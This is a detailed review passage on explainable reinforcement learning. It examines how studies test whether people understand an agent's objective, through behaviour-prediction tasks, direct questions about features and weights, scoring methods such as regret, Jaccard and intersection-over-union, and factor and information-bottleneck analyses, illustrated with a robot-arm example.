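*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested how well 124 people, none of them computer science students, could predict an agent's next move. The agent controlled a tank in the middle of a map with four quadrants, and at each of 14 decision points it had to attack one quadrant. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points if it or its friends were damaged. It had learned to play by trial and error over 30,000 games.

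At each decision point, participants studied the map, predicted the agent's target, gave their reasons and then watched what the agent did. One group received no further help. A second saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the map that most affect the agent's estimates. A third saw bars that split the agent's expected future score by source, such as damage to enemy forts. A fourth saw both the saliency maps and the bars.

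No group got better over the session, even though everyone saw the right answer after every prediction. Accuracy varied from one decision to the next. It was at or below chance in all four groups when the agent attacked an enemy that was neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar ones. Nobody in the group that saw only the bars predicted the first of these attacks.

The agent also ignored enemy tanks unless nothing else was left to attack, even when a tank threatened a friendly city. A longer account of the experiment, *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (2020), quotes a participant who reasoned that "before attacking you need to save your territory first". This was wrong about the agent, though it may well be how the participant would have played.

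People who saw both explanations wrote significantly better descriptions of how the agent worked than people who saw neither. Yet at three of the 14 decision points, they made the worst predictions of any group, and people with no explanation made the best. Comments from the people who saw both explanations suggest that they were trying to use everything they had seen. At one of these points, a participant with no explanation correctly expected the agent to attack the enemy with the lowest health. Anderson and colleagues warn that effects cancel out when such different situations are pooled, so an average over the 14 decisions would have hidden these differences.

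The agent's errors make participants' predictions harder to score. It learned its estimates while still making occasional random moves, some of which hit its friends, and the estimates still accounted for such accidents after the random moves had stopped. Only eight participants noticed, and all of them had seen the bars. Someone who knew exactly how the game awarded points could still have mispredicted this agent, because the test scored beliefs about its policy, not about the reward it was trained on.

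### Giving credit for near misses

Marking each prediction as right or wrong works less well as the number of options grows. In *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* (Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues, 2024), 86 people predicted an agent's moves in a version of noughts and crosses with 36 squares and a winning line of four. On four successive predictions, 10, 3, 3 and 80 people picked the exact square. Three out of 86 is about what random guessing among the free squares would give, and the last move was an obvious win. Predictions that almost everyone gets wrong, or almost everyone gets right, can't show which of two groups understands the agent better.

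On the second prediction, however, 62% of people chose the same wrong square, which the agent ranked among its four best moves. Koujalgi and colleagues therefore propose three ways of giving partial credit, two of which can score a single prediction. Loss in value is the agent's estimate for its own move minus its estimate for the predicted move, or regret under the agent's own estimates. Loss in rank is the number of places by which the predicted move falls below the agent's choice. Predicting the second-best square always loses one rank, but the loss in value was 0.011 on the first prediction and 0.043 on the second, about four times as much. Loss in value is the better measure when the agent's estimates have a clear meaning, as they did here (the chance of winning minus the chance of losing). The third method scores a whole group. It orders the moves by how many people predicted each one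 and measures how far that order overlaps with the agent's ranking.

Partial credit measures errors more accurately, but so far it has revealed little about explanations. In the board-game study, right-or-wrong marking showed no differences among the eight groups, and partial credit showed one, on a single move (p = 0.04). When Koujalgi and colleagues applied partial credit to the predictions from the 124-person experiment, they found no difference between the four groups. They also point out that some floor and ceiling effects are real. If most people make the same mistake, a finer score won't separate them.

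### What makes a prediction hard

Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022), in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to estimate how hard a prediction will be before anyone attempts it. In one task, a robot delivers a package across a small grid. It loses 1 point for each step and 3 for mud, and gains 3.5 for recharging its battery. Participants knew which features affected the score but had to work out their weights by watching the robot. Coloured shapes replaced the mud and batteries so that people couldn't rely on their existing beliefs about mud.

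Suppose someone watches the robot take two extra steps to avoid one patch of mud. They can conclude that the robot's penalty for crossing mud is at least as large as its penalty for two steps, but not how much larger. Say they consider every penalty from 2 to 10 steps equally likely, and the true penalty is 3. On a new map where the detour again takes two extra steps, every penalty in that range leads to the correct prediction that the robot takes the detour. On another map where the detour takes four extra steps, the robot crosses the mud, and only penalties below 4, a quarter of the range, lead to that prediction.

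Lee and colleagues define difficulty as one divided by this overlap, so the first map has a difficulty of 1 and the second a difficulty of 4. With more features, the same calculation compares two regions in the space of possible weights, those the person might believe and those that would produce the correct path. Lee (2024), in *Improving the Transparency of Agent Decision Making to Humans Using Demonstrations*, contrasts this with a cruder measure that considers only the second region. That measure can rate a map as easy because many weights produce the correct path, even if the person believes none of them.

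To test the measure, Lee and colleagues recruited 216 people and excluded four as extreme outliers. Each person learned about three robots from five to seven demonstrations per robot, then drew the path each robot would take on six new maps (two easy, two medium and two hard). Only an optimal path counted as correct. People got 86% of the easy maps right, 71% of the medium ones and 40% of the hard ones. They were less confident on harder maps (rank correlation −0.36).

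These results support using the measure to rank maps, but not to infer what an individual believes. Lee and colleagues didn't measure anyone's beliefs. They assumed that after the demonstrations everyone knew only which features were good and which were bad. The correlation with confidence is also moderate. It shows that people tended to feel less sure on harder maps, not that they knew which of their answers were wrong.

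The experiment also shows that the choice of test questions can determine whether a researcher would recommend or reject a method. Some participants saw demonstrations that the researchers chose to contradict what a viewer would probably expect by that point. They did better than the other participants on hard maps (44% against 37%) but worse on easy ones (83% against 90%), with no significant difference overall.

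### Copying the robot or reasoning about it

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 use these designs or variations on them. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) reused demonstrations from the same line of research and had 39 people draw paths for two robots on new maps. Thirty of them returned 24 to 36 hours later for a second test. During the lessons, one group only predicted paths, a second also explained their predictions, and a third corrected a wrong path and explained the error. Narayan scored each drawing on whether it was optimal and on plain regret, which is the best path's reward minus the reward of the person's path. This measure avoids the problem with negative totals. Neither score differed significantly between the groups on either test. The two groups that wrote explanations improved slightly between tests and the other group got slightly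 worse, but with so few people this could easily be chance.

The explanations are more useful because they show how people arrived at their predictions. Two coders sorted 363 of them. Some referred to costs and trade-offs, and others to earlier examples that the person was trying to copy. Of the 25 people who wrote explanations, 15 mostly reasoned about costs and trade-offs, and they generally predicted better than the rest. Only two people mostly copied earlier examples, so the comparison is at most suggestive. Narayan also notes that people who naturally think in terms of rewards may simply be better at this kind of test.

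Researchers have the same concern about software that predicts behaviour. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) compared how well 25 people and several algorithms predicted what scripted agents would do next. The paper's own algorithm did well at first, but it might only have been picking up repeated patterns. The researchers therefore tested it again with the agent in a new setting, and its predictions remained accurate. Changing the setting would be an equally good check on a person who has watched the same robot for an hour.

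*One Policy, Infinite NPCs* (2026) tested the reverse task, inferring a personality from behaviour. Thirty people read sequences of a game character's actions and chose which of two personality descriptions had produced each one. They were right in 68% of 900 answers, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy again varied widely between items. On half of the 30 items, at least 80% of people were right, but on five items more than 60% chose the wrong personality.

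*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) tested something closer to comprehension than prediction. Its 20 participants answered questions about how several learned agents coordinated their tasks, and they did better with a summary that showed the cooperation directly than with a separate graph for each agent. This result doesn't show whether they could predict behaviour in a situation the summary doesn't cover, which is harder than answering questions about the summary.

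The car, tank, delivery robot and game character existed only on a screen. Someone predicting what a real arm will do would also have to judge distances by eye and guess how far the arm can bend, so accuracy on a grid probably overstates how well owners would predict an arm's movements at a kitchen table.

### What a correct prediction proves

A person can score well on a prediction test while misunderstanding the robot's objective, because a false belief can still lead to many correct predictions. Suppose an owner thinks that a robot arm avoids laptops when it actually ignores them. If the laptop sits at the far end of the table, away from the arm's route, in nine of ten test arrangements, the owner predicts those nine routes correctly and scores 90%. The one wrong prediction is for the arrangement in which the arm could hit and damage the laptop.

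The owner may be predicting from habit rather than from a belief about the reward. Anyone who has watched the arm take the same route twenty times can predict the twenty-first. Participants in the study by Huang and colleagues seem to have relied on such a habit when they expected the simulated car to repeat the one manoeuvre they had seen, even in traffic that called for the other.

New situations expose the error only if the true and false beliefs lead to different predictions. The later version of the arm puts a weight of 0.8 on distance from the laptop and 0.6 on shortness. The detour stays a metre from the laptop and earns 0.8. If the shortcut saves 1.2 metres, it earns 0.72, and the arm takes the detour. If the shortcut saves 1.5 metres, it earns 0.9, and the arm takes the shortcut. Ana, who believes the two weights are the other way round, expects the shortcut both times. Ben, who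 thinks only the laptop matters, expects the detour both times. Each gets one answer right, as would anyone who always gives the same answer.

Someone who reasons from weights on these two features and answers both questions correctly must believe that shortness matters between 0.67 and 0.83 times as much as distance from the laptop. The true figure is 0.75. Either question alone would have left a much wider range, so it helps to ask about cases on both sides of the point where the robot's choice changes.

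A wrong prediction can also have several causes. The owner may have the weights wrong, may have them right but plan badly, or may not know which routes the arm's planner considers. Asking for a reason with each prediction, as Anderson and colleagues did, helps separate these causes, although the stated reason may not match what the person would say if asked about the weights directly.

Questions close to the robot's tipping point reveal the most about what a person believes, but wrong answers to them have low regret. Ana's has a regret of 0.08 and Ben's 0.1. A researcher who wants to know whether it is safe to leave the owner alone with the arm should include arrangements where a wrong prediction would have high regret, such as an open laptop directly under the shortest route.

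## What do people answer when asked directly about features and weights?

When asked directly what a robot's goals are, people tend to name the obvious ones, and some add goals the robot does not have. They can sometimes tell which of two features has more weight, but they often fail when the weights are close. Their answers also depend on how much the question reveals. The owner of the coffee-carrying arm might not mention the laptop in an open description, but might still tick "distance from the laptop" on a list.

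Direct questions still help researchers tell whether a person's wrong prediction came from a mistaken belief about the weights or from bad planning.

### Asking for a description

An open question such as "What is the arm trying to do?" gives the fewest hints about the features. If the owner replies "keep away from the laptop", they thought of that feature without prompting. They may also mention something the researcher hadn't considered.

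Hilpert, Baraka and colleagues (2025), in *Can you see how I learn?*, showed 34 people videos of two simulated robots learning their tasks. One cleaned a room full of vases, and the other pushed a box of medication across a table. After each video, participants wrote down what goals they thought the robot had. About three quarters of their statements about goals named outcomes, such as cleaning up the dirt or moving the box to the target. Participants had already read a description of each robot's objectives and rewards, so this result is weaker evidence that they could infer the goals from the videos.

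The goals that people added are more revealing, because people may have been describing what they would want from the robot (θ*) when asked what it had learned (θ_R). The medication robot earned reward for bringing the box closer to the target and for delivering it, but one participant thought the robot wanted to "safely place it across the table for the patient". In earlier interviews with nine people, one said that a game character was trying to reach the exit "as safely as possible", although its reward did not include safety.

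The interviewers asked an open question, "What do you think is going on in the brain of the agent?", but Hilpert and colleagues accept that its wording may have encouraged people to describe the agent as if it were human. The procedure also affects how many ideas people mention. Interviewees who watched the learning process in short clips made about three times as many statements as those who watched full-length videos.

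When participants leave a feature out of their answers, it is hard to tell whether they were unaware of it. At the end of the tank-game experiment by Anderson and colleagues, participants described the steps in the agent's method. Only 46 of the 124 wrote that it was trying to maximise its score, but some of the others may have thought this too obvious to mention. Of the 46, 36 had seen the bars that split the agent's expected score by source, and may have learned from them how to phrase the agent's goal as well as what it was.

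### Turning descriptions into scores

Before researchers can score free answers, they have to code them by labelling the ideas each one contains. For example, "It seems nervous around electronics" might count as a mention of the laptop feature. A coder who knows the robot's reward can easily read such an answer too generously. If two independent coders reach different results, a difference between two groups of participants may only reflect who coded their answers.

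Anderson and colleagues used 18 codes to label the answers. Two researchers independently coded the same 20% of the answers and agreed more than 80% of the time. One of them then coded the rest. They measured agreement with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of codes both coders assigned by the number that at least one of them assigned. If one coder finds "laptop" and "height" in an answer and the other finds "laptop" and "speed", they share one code out of three.

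The Jaccard index is stricter than percentage agreement when an idea is rare. Suppose two coders each find an idea in five of 100 answers, but never in the same answer. They agree on 90 answers, because neither found the idea there, but their Jaccard index is 0.

Anderson and colleagues gave answers 25% for each of four basic ideas about the agent, with small additions for finer points and small deductions for errors. Varying these small amounts had little effect on the comparison between groups. Hilpert and colleagues sorted 816 answers into 1,105 statements over several rounds, but they did not measure agreement between coders and recommend that future studies do so. Their counts are therefore best treated as rough. Even high agreement would not show that the counts were accurate, since two coders who follow the same overgenerous rule will agree.

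### Picking features from a list

Asking owners to pick features from a list removes the need to code free-text answers, but it also tells them which features might matter. Researchers therefore mix in decoys, which are plausible features that the robot does not use. Without decoys, an owner who ticks everything identifies every feature correctly. Implausible decoys are no better than none, because anyone can rule out a feature such as the colour of the mug.

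Merker and colleagues used a language model to judge which features were likely to matter, given a description of the task. A researcher could find convincing decoys by choosing features that such a model rates as relevant but the robot ignores. The list should stay short, because Merker and colleagues warn that presenting many candidate features overloads people and makes their feedback worse.

Habibian and colleagues used no decoys in their online study. They explained three preferences to 50 people: how high the robot should carry an object, how far it should stay from a ball, and whether it should finish above a bowl. After watching the robot ask questions, participants rated from 1 to 5 how well it had learned each preference. On average, they correctly rated the robot as less sure about the preferences it had not learned. The study shows that people can judge a robot's uncertainty about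 features that have been explained to them, but it doesn't show that they would have thought of the bowl themselves.

Average ratings can also hide disagreement. In a later study with ten people, the researchers prevented a robot from learning which cup to pick up. When the robot chose its questions only to gather information, the average ratings were near the middle of the scale for every preference, including the two it had learned. Everyone may have been unsure, or some people may have been confident that the robot had learned a preference while others were confident that it had not.

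### The intersection-over-union score

Sanneman and Shah propose the same score for free descriptions and for selections from a list. The person names the features and puts them in order of importance. The researcher breaks the answer into elements, which are the features themselves and the order of each pair, and does the same for the robot's reward:

score = elements in both lists / elements in at least one list

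Suppose the arm gives the most weight to distance from the laptop (A), then to a short route (B), then to low height (C). The owner names A, then B, then keeping the mug upright (D).

| | Features | Rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | A, B, C | A over B, A over C, B over C |
| Owner | A, B, D | A over B, A over D, B over D |

Each list has six elements. The two lists share three (A, B, and the ranking of A over B) and contain nine different elements altogether, so the score is 3/9, or one third.

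A single score of a third is weak evidence that the owner understands anything, because it is not far above guessing. Someone who picked three features at random from a list of six and put them in a random order would score 0.19 on average, and over a quarter of such guesses would score at least a third.

Quite different mistakes can also get the same score. An owner who names A, B and C in reverse order also gets a third, even though they know every feature the arm uses. An owner who names only A and B gets a half, so the owner who named D would have scored higher by leaving it out.

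The score also does not depend on the size of the weights. If the arm's weights are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, an owner who believes they are 0.8, 0.02 and 0.01 has the order right and gets full marks. But this owner thinks the arm would add up to 40 metres to its route to get one metre further from the laptop, when the true figure is about 1.3 metres. The order can also change if the researcher measures the features in different units.

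The answers can also leave out the sign of a weight. If the list just says "distance from the laptop", an owner who wrongly thinks the arm tries to get close to the laptop can tick it, rank it first and score 1. Asking for the direction as well, and counting "close to the laptop" and "away from the laptop" as different features, would fix this and lower the owner's score to a third. Sanneman and Shah (2023), in *Validating metrics for reward alignment in human-autonomy teaming*, later examined the feature scores together with the behaviour-prediction scores.

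### Ranking features in pairs

Pairwise questions name every feature and ask only which of two matters more. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) used such questions to test 127 people on simulated cars and 159 people on agents that played Pac-Man. For each pair of reward components, such as speed and driving in the right-hand lane, participants chose the one the agent prioritised or said that the agent was indifferent. Random guessing among the three answers would be right a third of the time.

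Some participants saw score bars like those in the tank game, while the others saw only videos. Those who saw score bars did better in both settings. Participants also differed in whether they saw typical moments or moments when the agent's choice mattered most.

One car earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. People who saw the bars answered this close comparison correctly 55% of the time when shown important moments and 44% when shown typical ones. People who didn't see the bars were right 26% and 18% of the time, which is worse than guessing. No group got more than 31% right for a Pac-Man agent that only slightly favoured eating blue ghosts over eating normal pills.

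The bars did better partly because of the question participants were asked. They named the components and showed their sizes, so participants could read much of the answer off the chart. One wrote that "the graph clearly shows the preference for normal pills". Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the bars may have suited the task too well. *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* has a similar problem. It found that showing people the reward directly worked well however many features the reward had, but a direct question asked after such a display may mostly test reading and memory.

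Pac-Man also shows that "cares about more" can refer to the reward for a single pill or ghost, or to the agent's overall priorities. A normal pill earned 1 point, a power pill 5, and a blue ghost at least 20, but an agent trained on these rewards concentrated on normal pills because the maze contains so many of them. Septon and colleagues therefore worked out the right answers by watching each agent play several full games and checking its expected scores. A participant who had memorised the points table would have said that this agent cared most about ghosts, and would have lost marks. The question should specify which meaning is intended.

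A later study from the same line of research, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023), showed people videos of what a car did and what would have happened if it had taken its second-best action. Among 115 participants, those who saw the videos got 42% of comparisons right, those who saw the bars got 45%, and those who saw both got 64%. People who saw only a summary of the car's behaviour got 31% right. A second experiment with 49 people gave similar results for the three explanations. Guessing between two answers would give 50%, so the 42% and 45% scores beat guessing only if participants could also answer that the car had no preference.

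Seeing both explanations helped most with a car whose two strongest preferences, for changing lanes and for the right-hand lane, tended to go together. A car has to change lanes to reach the right-hand lane, so it is hard to tell from watching which preference explains the move.

Differences in format also make results hard to compare across studies. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) reports that participants scored 50% of the maximum on a test of agent understanding after seeing altered game images, and compares this with 37% and 60% in other studies. Readers cannot tell how much of the gap comes from the explanations without knowing what score guessing would produce in each study.

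### Putting numbers on the weights

A numerical question can distinguish two owners who rank the features in the same order, but people may not be able to answer so precisely. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), people compared patients who needed a kidney and then considered five descriptions of how they might have decided. Most preferred the one in which a person gives each feature a weight and adds up the results. But when discussing the weights, they could say only that some features counted more than others.

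These participants were describing their own decisions, and describing a robot after watching it for twenty minutes will probably be harder. Many participants also confused the strategy they had used with the one they would recommend as a policy. The arm's owner could similarly give the weights they think the arm should have instead of the weights they think it has.

The response format can influence the numbers people give. Asking the owner to divide 100 points among three features suggests that all three matter, and an owner who does not know the weights can simply split the points evenly. It is more concrete to ask about a trade-off, such as how much longer a route the arm would accept to stay one metre further from the laptop. With weights of 0.8 on laptop distance and 0.6 on shortness, the answer is 0.8/0.6, or about 1.3 metres. Ana, who has the two weights the wrong way round, would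 say 0.75 metres. Ben, who thinks that only the laptop matters, would say that there is no limit. Their answers do not change if the researcher's software stores distances in centimetres.

People's stated weights may still disagree with their other judgments. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), which compares what people say they value in AI responses with what they reward, considers several explanations for a weak link between the two. People may have limited insight into their own judgments, the researcher's measure of a feature may not match what people perceive, or a feature's importance may vary with the context. All three could affect the arm's owner, who might be unaware of what guides their predictions, might judge distance from the edge of the screen when the robot measures it from the laptop's centre, or might believe that the arm avoids the laptop only when the mug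 is full. If better measures of the features bring the stated weights closer to the predictions, the original measures were probably part of the problem.

### Judging whole reward functions

In the format that reveals the most to the owner, they rank complete reward functions by how well each describes the arm. The owner only has to recognise a good description, without recalling a feature or producing a number. The ranking can show which of several specific beliefs is closest to the owner's, provided that one of the options resembles it.

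Even experts can find recognition difficult. Many of the 11 practitioners tested by Muslimani and colleagues struggled when they were given only the reward functions, but three made no mistakes. Since the same display can be clear to one person and nearly useless to another, a poor score does not necessarily mean that someone has a wrong belief about the robot. They may have a good idea of what it will do but be unable to recognise that behaviour in a list of weights.

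The researcher also has to decide which ranking is correct. If an owner ranks Ben's weights above Ana's, that answer is wrong by cosine similarity but right by the correlation between route scores in the kitchen.

### When people think in different features

The main objection to direct probes is that people may not think in the robot's features at all. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) describes the problem formally by giving the person their own set of features, Ω:

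G(ξ) = Σ λ_ω(ξ)·R_ω, summed over every feature ω in Ω

Here λ_ω(ξ) is how strongly feature ω is present in the trajectory ξ, R_ω is how much the person likes that feature, and G(ξ) is the trajectory's total value to them. The formula has the same form as the robot's reward, but the person's features may not match the robot's.

People's own words suggest that they often don't think of a feature as having a single fixed weight. In *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025), people described how they wanted a robot to behave near a stove. Several wanted its hand to stay further away the hotter the stove was. One wrote, "Past a certain distance, I don't care where the robot is." A single fixed weight on distance can't express either preference. These people were describing what they wanted, but an owner could make the same kind of assumption about what a robot has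 learned. Suppose an owner believes that the arm keeps half a metre from the laptop and gains nothing by moving further away, when it actually earns more reward for every extra centimetre. The owner would tick "distance from the laptop" and get credit for it despite being wrong about how distance affects the reward.

Sometimes a mismatch makes no difference until the scene changes. If the owner says that the arm is "careful around electronics" and the laptop is the only electronic device on the table, the description leads to the right predictions. If a phone is then placed beside the route, the owner will expect the arm to avoid it, but it won't. A coder who treats "electronics" as another word for "laptop" therefore marks a mistaken belief as correct.

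Researchers usually answer the objection by asking open questions before showing any list. The owner's first answer then shows which features they use without help, and the list shows which of the robot's features they recognise. The owner should not be able to change the first answer after seeing the list. The researcher can then ask about unclear words, for instance whether the arm would also avoid a phone, but should score that answer separately because the question may have made the owner think of the phone.

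Septon and colleagues suggest building the robot's reward components from the ones that users name. This would make the questions easier to answer, but it works only if the robot can measure what people have in mind. It is also too late for a robot that has already learned from other features. An open question can show that such a robot's owner thinks in terms of "electronics", but the researcher still has to decide how much credit to give the answer.

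## Do prediction tests and direct questions measure the same thing?

Prediction tests and direct questions measure overlapping things, but a good score on one does not guarantee a good score on the other. The owner of the coffee-carrying arm has to know what its reward function contains to answer a question about weights. They also have to work out which available route earns the most reward to predict a route from those weights. But they may predict the right route for a reason unrelated to the reward.

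### Feature alignment and policy alignment

Sanneman and Shah tested their scores in an experiment with human participants, then used factor analysis to see which scores go together. Factor analysis uses the correlations between people's scores on several tests to find a smaller number of underlying quantities that could have produced those correlations. Each test gets a loading on each quantity, a number that shows how closely the test follows that quantity. Tests with high loadings on the same quantity probably have something in common.

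*Transparent Value Alignment* (Sanneman, 2023) reports an analysis of four scores that pointed to two components, feature alignment and policy alignment. Feature alignment is how similar a person's features and weights are to the robot's, and policy alignment is how similar the resulting behaviour is.

Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023) found in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* that the policy scores had weaker loadings than the feature scores. They think this is probably because turning a reward into a plan takes extra work. Squaring a score's loading gives the share of its variation that it has in common with the component, so a loading of 0.8 means 64% is shared and a loading of 0.5 means only 25% is. The rest comes from luck or from something specific to the test, such as skill at finding routes on a map.

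The result is a good reason not to substitute one kind of test for the other, but it does not show that the two kinds of understanding are unrelated. Suppose two feature scores correlate with each other at 0.7, two policy scores do the same, and each feature score correlates with each policy score at 0.3. A common rule keeps a component only if it accounts for more variation than a single test would, and by that rule these four scores have two components. If the 0.3 were 0.4, the second component would fall just short of the threshold, and the analyst would report only one. In a sample of 50 people, chance alone can easily move a correlation by 0.1.

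It is also unclear what separates the groups. People answer feature questions by naming or sorting things, and policy questions by looking at routes. Someone who is good with maps might do well on every policy test regardless of what they knew about the reward. A researcher could check this by asking about behaviour in words, for instance whether the arm would go a metre out of its way to stay clear of the laptop. The components would probably reflect what people know if answers to that question correlated with scores on the map tests, but might only reflect the answer format if they correlated with scores on the lists.

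In their 2021 proposal, Sanneman and Shah had already divided four measures into a feature group and a policy group, and a pattern predicted in advance is more convincing than one named afterwards. But a factor analysis can only find components that the tests measure. Knowing how sure the robot is of its weights might well be a third component, and it would not appear unless at least one test covered it.

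Nobody seems to have repeated the factor analysis in 2025 or 2026. A review, *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), cites the two components as describing the match between stakeholders' goals and an agent's reward function, a comparison of θ* with θ_R. Testing what the arm's owner believes about its objective means comparing θ_H with θ_R. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah point out that the same scores can be used for both comparisons, but a pattern found in one may not hold in the other, since people have usually had years to form their own goals and perhaps twenty minutes to form a belief about the robot's.

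### Right weights, wrong route

The arm still has a weight of 0.8 on distance from the laptop and 0.6 on shortness. Carla has read these weights and can recite them. She sees the detour, the shortcut and the middle route, and reasons that the arm will take the detour because the laptop has the larger weight. But the middle route is nearly as far from the laptop and much shorter, so its reward is 1.12, compared with 0.8 for the detour. Carla's regret is 0.32, the same as Ben's.

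When the 11 practitioners tested by Muslimani and colleagues had only the reward functions to go on, like Carla, they often chose badly. They also took about twice as long on average as when they had the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, although that difference was not statistically significant.

Dan makes the opposite mistake. The laptop in his kitchen always sits by the window, and he believes the arm is keeping away from the window. He predicts every route correctly, even though the window is not in the reward function. His predictions will start to fail if someone moves the laptop.

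In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) show that a correct prediction may reveal little about a goal. They trained agents to play Ms. Pac-Man with one of four goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as fast as possible. One hundred people saw moments from the game, each with an explanation of the agent's decision, and picked the goal they thought the agent was pursuing. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

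When the explanation described the agent's next action, participants chose the right goal 28.7% of the time. The description effectively gave them the answer to a next-move prediction question but almost no information about the goal. They did better with the agent whose goal was to survive (46.5%), though "survive" was also their most common answer (144 of 400), so some of that success probably came from a habit of choosing it.

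Videos of the agent acting in a similar situation raised accuracy to 53.0%, which suggests that people learn more about a goal from a longer stretch of behaviour than from a single move. Accuracy still ranged from 69.3% for the agent that hunted pills and ghosts to 40.5% for the one that ate dots. People often confused these two, whose strategies overlap. Participants were told what the agent would do, so the experiment does not show how well people would have named the goal after correctly predicting the agent's behaviour themselves.

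### Which mistake matters

Carla's mistake is more serious than Dan's for someone who lives with the arm, because she can't predict where the mug will go. Dan can predict this, at least until someone moves the furniture.

Dan's mistake is worse for teaching. Suppose he wants his coffee put down nearer the window, and guides the arm 0.4 metres closer than it would have gone, without changing the length of the route. He means to teach it that the window is fine. The arm has a feature for the laptop but none for the window, and the mug is now 0.4 metres closer to the laptop. With a step size of 0.5, the correction rule cuts the laptop weight from 0.8 to 0.6. In the experiment by Merker and colleagues, some participants watched an arm's best attempt and then picked the wrong feature to demonstrate. They may have made a mistake like Dan's.

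Carla can also make mistakes as a teacher even though she knows the weights. If the arm's weights are exactly what she wants, she may still be surprised when it takes the middle route, conclude that its weight for the laptop is too low, and correct the arm when it was already right.

*A Generalized Acquisition Function* (2024) and Wehner's *Counterfactual Explanations of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) both note that when a robot's behaviour looks wrong, it can be unclear whether the reward or the policy learning caused the problem. With people, a researcher can at least ask a follow-up question. If Carla picks the middle route when each route's distance and length are written beside it, she had probably misjudged the routes on the map. If she still picks the detour, she is not trading one feature off against the other.

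### More features, more work

The difference between the two kinds of score also matters when researchers compare explanations. The 2022 experiments in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* varied the number of features in the reward function. With more features, people reported a higher workload and understood the reward less well. Direct information about the reward worked well regardless of the number of features, but giving people all or nearly all of it came with a higher workload.

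Abstractions, which group related features, supported understanding better than anything except direct information. When the reward had many features, they also came with a lower workload and better ratings from participants. For the arm, an abstraction might replace separate weights for a laptop, a phone and a tablet with "keeps liquids away from electronics". The single rule is easier to remember, but if the arm has a weight of 0.8 for the laptop and 0.1 for the phone, it hides a difference that the phone's owner would want to know. Sanneman's thesis therefore stresses that the right abstraction depends on the setting and the user.

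The thesis also reports experiments that varied how many tasks people had to do at once and how many robots shared the work. Participants rated scenarios more favourably when they involved more robots. Sanneman suggests that a larger number of robots with simple, separate plans may be easier to interpret than a few robots with complicated ones.

Giving people direct information about a robot's objective has a built-in advantage on questions they can answer from memory. Higher scores on those questions would mean more to an owner like Carla if people also got better at predicting what the robot will do.

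### The information-bottleneck study

People can group features by hand, but Sanneman and colleagues wanted software to do it, and to predict how well people would understand the result. They used the information bottleneck, a method for compressing one thing while keeping what it reveals about another. Here X stands for the features, Y for the reward and Z for the groups that appear in the explanation. The method looks for the groups that maximise

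I(Y;Z) − β·I(X;Z)

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. The first term favours groups that reveal a lot about the reward. The second, which Sanneman and colleagues call complexity, penalises detail about the features. A larger β makes the penalty stronger and the groups coarser.

For example, the table could be split into four equally common bands by distance from the laptop, with rewards of 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1. A single group of all four bands has a complexity of 0 bits, two groups of two have 1 bit, and four separate groups have 2 bits. Grouping the two nearest bands together and the two furthest together makes the best guesses at the reward 0.1 and 0.9, with an average squared error of 0.01. Grouping alternate bands makes the best guesses 0.4 and 0.6, with an error of 0.16.

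Both pairs of groups reveal exactly 1 bit about the reward, but the first is the better explanation. Mutual information does not account for the size of an error, so Sanneman and colleagues judged their explanations by the average squared error, which they call distortion.

They tested the explanations in two settings, each with 45 participants after exclusions. In the first, people had to cross a five-by-five grid and collect as much reward as possible. Rewards decreased smoothly from a peak in one version of the grid and were random in the other. In the second setting, people planned a path to collect coloured samples, and the reward depended on how blue each sample was. The explanations were heat maps with one to eight groups. Some deliberately grouped squares by column or colours by redness, which gave people the same amount of detail but less useful information about the reward.

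After each explanation, participants ranked features by importance, drew the best route and rated their workload. The feature-ranking score compared only the order of the features, because participants already had the list. The route score, called "best demonstration", was scaled from the worst possible route to the best, which avoids the problem of negative totals. The table shows rank correlations.

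| Setting | Feature ranking and distortion | Best demonstration and distortion | Workload and complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, random rewards | −0.83 | −0.68 | 0.53 |
| Grid, smooth rewards | −0.97 | −0.63 | 0.23 (not significant) |
| Colours, smooth rewards | −0.47 | Not significant | 0.24 (not significant) |
| Colours, stepped rewards | −0.40 | Not significant | 0.18 (not significant) |

Participants given worse explanations ranked features less accurately in both settings, but chose worse routes only in the grid. When Sanneman and colleagues pooled data from the two reward functions and accounted for differences between participants, workload rose with explanation complexity in both settings. A designer could therefore decide how much work users can tolerate, then look for the least distorted explanation within that limit.

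Sanneman and colleagues offer two reasons why the two scores did not correlate in the colour setting. Some people found the best path by guessing, even when the explanation was useless. The heat map was also separate from the grid where people drew their paths, so they had to translate between the two. In the first setting, the heat map covered the squares they had to cross. The gap between the two scores may therefore depend partly on how an explanation is drawn.

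The correlation of −0.97 is less impressive than it looks because reward in the grid depended only on location. People could read much of the ranking off the heat map, and when the map was coarse, they could not distinguish squares in the same group. The correlations also relate each score to the explanation rather than to the other score, so they do not show whether the people who ranked features well also drew good routes.

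### The case for a composite score

In their 2021 proposal, Sanneman and Shah planned three equally weighted composite scores, one for the feature measures, one for the policy measures and one for all the measures. A composite gives researchers a single number for comparing explanations, and averaging several noisy tests of the same thing makes the result more reliable. That is a good reason to combine two feature scores but a much weaker reason to combine a feature score with a policy score.

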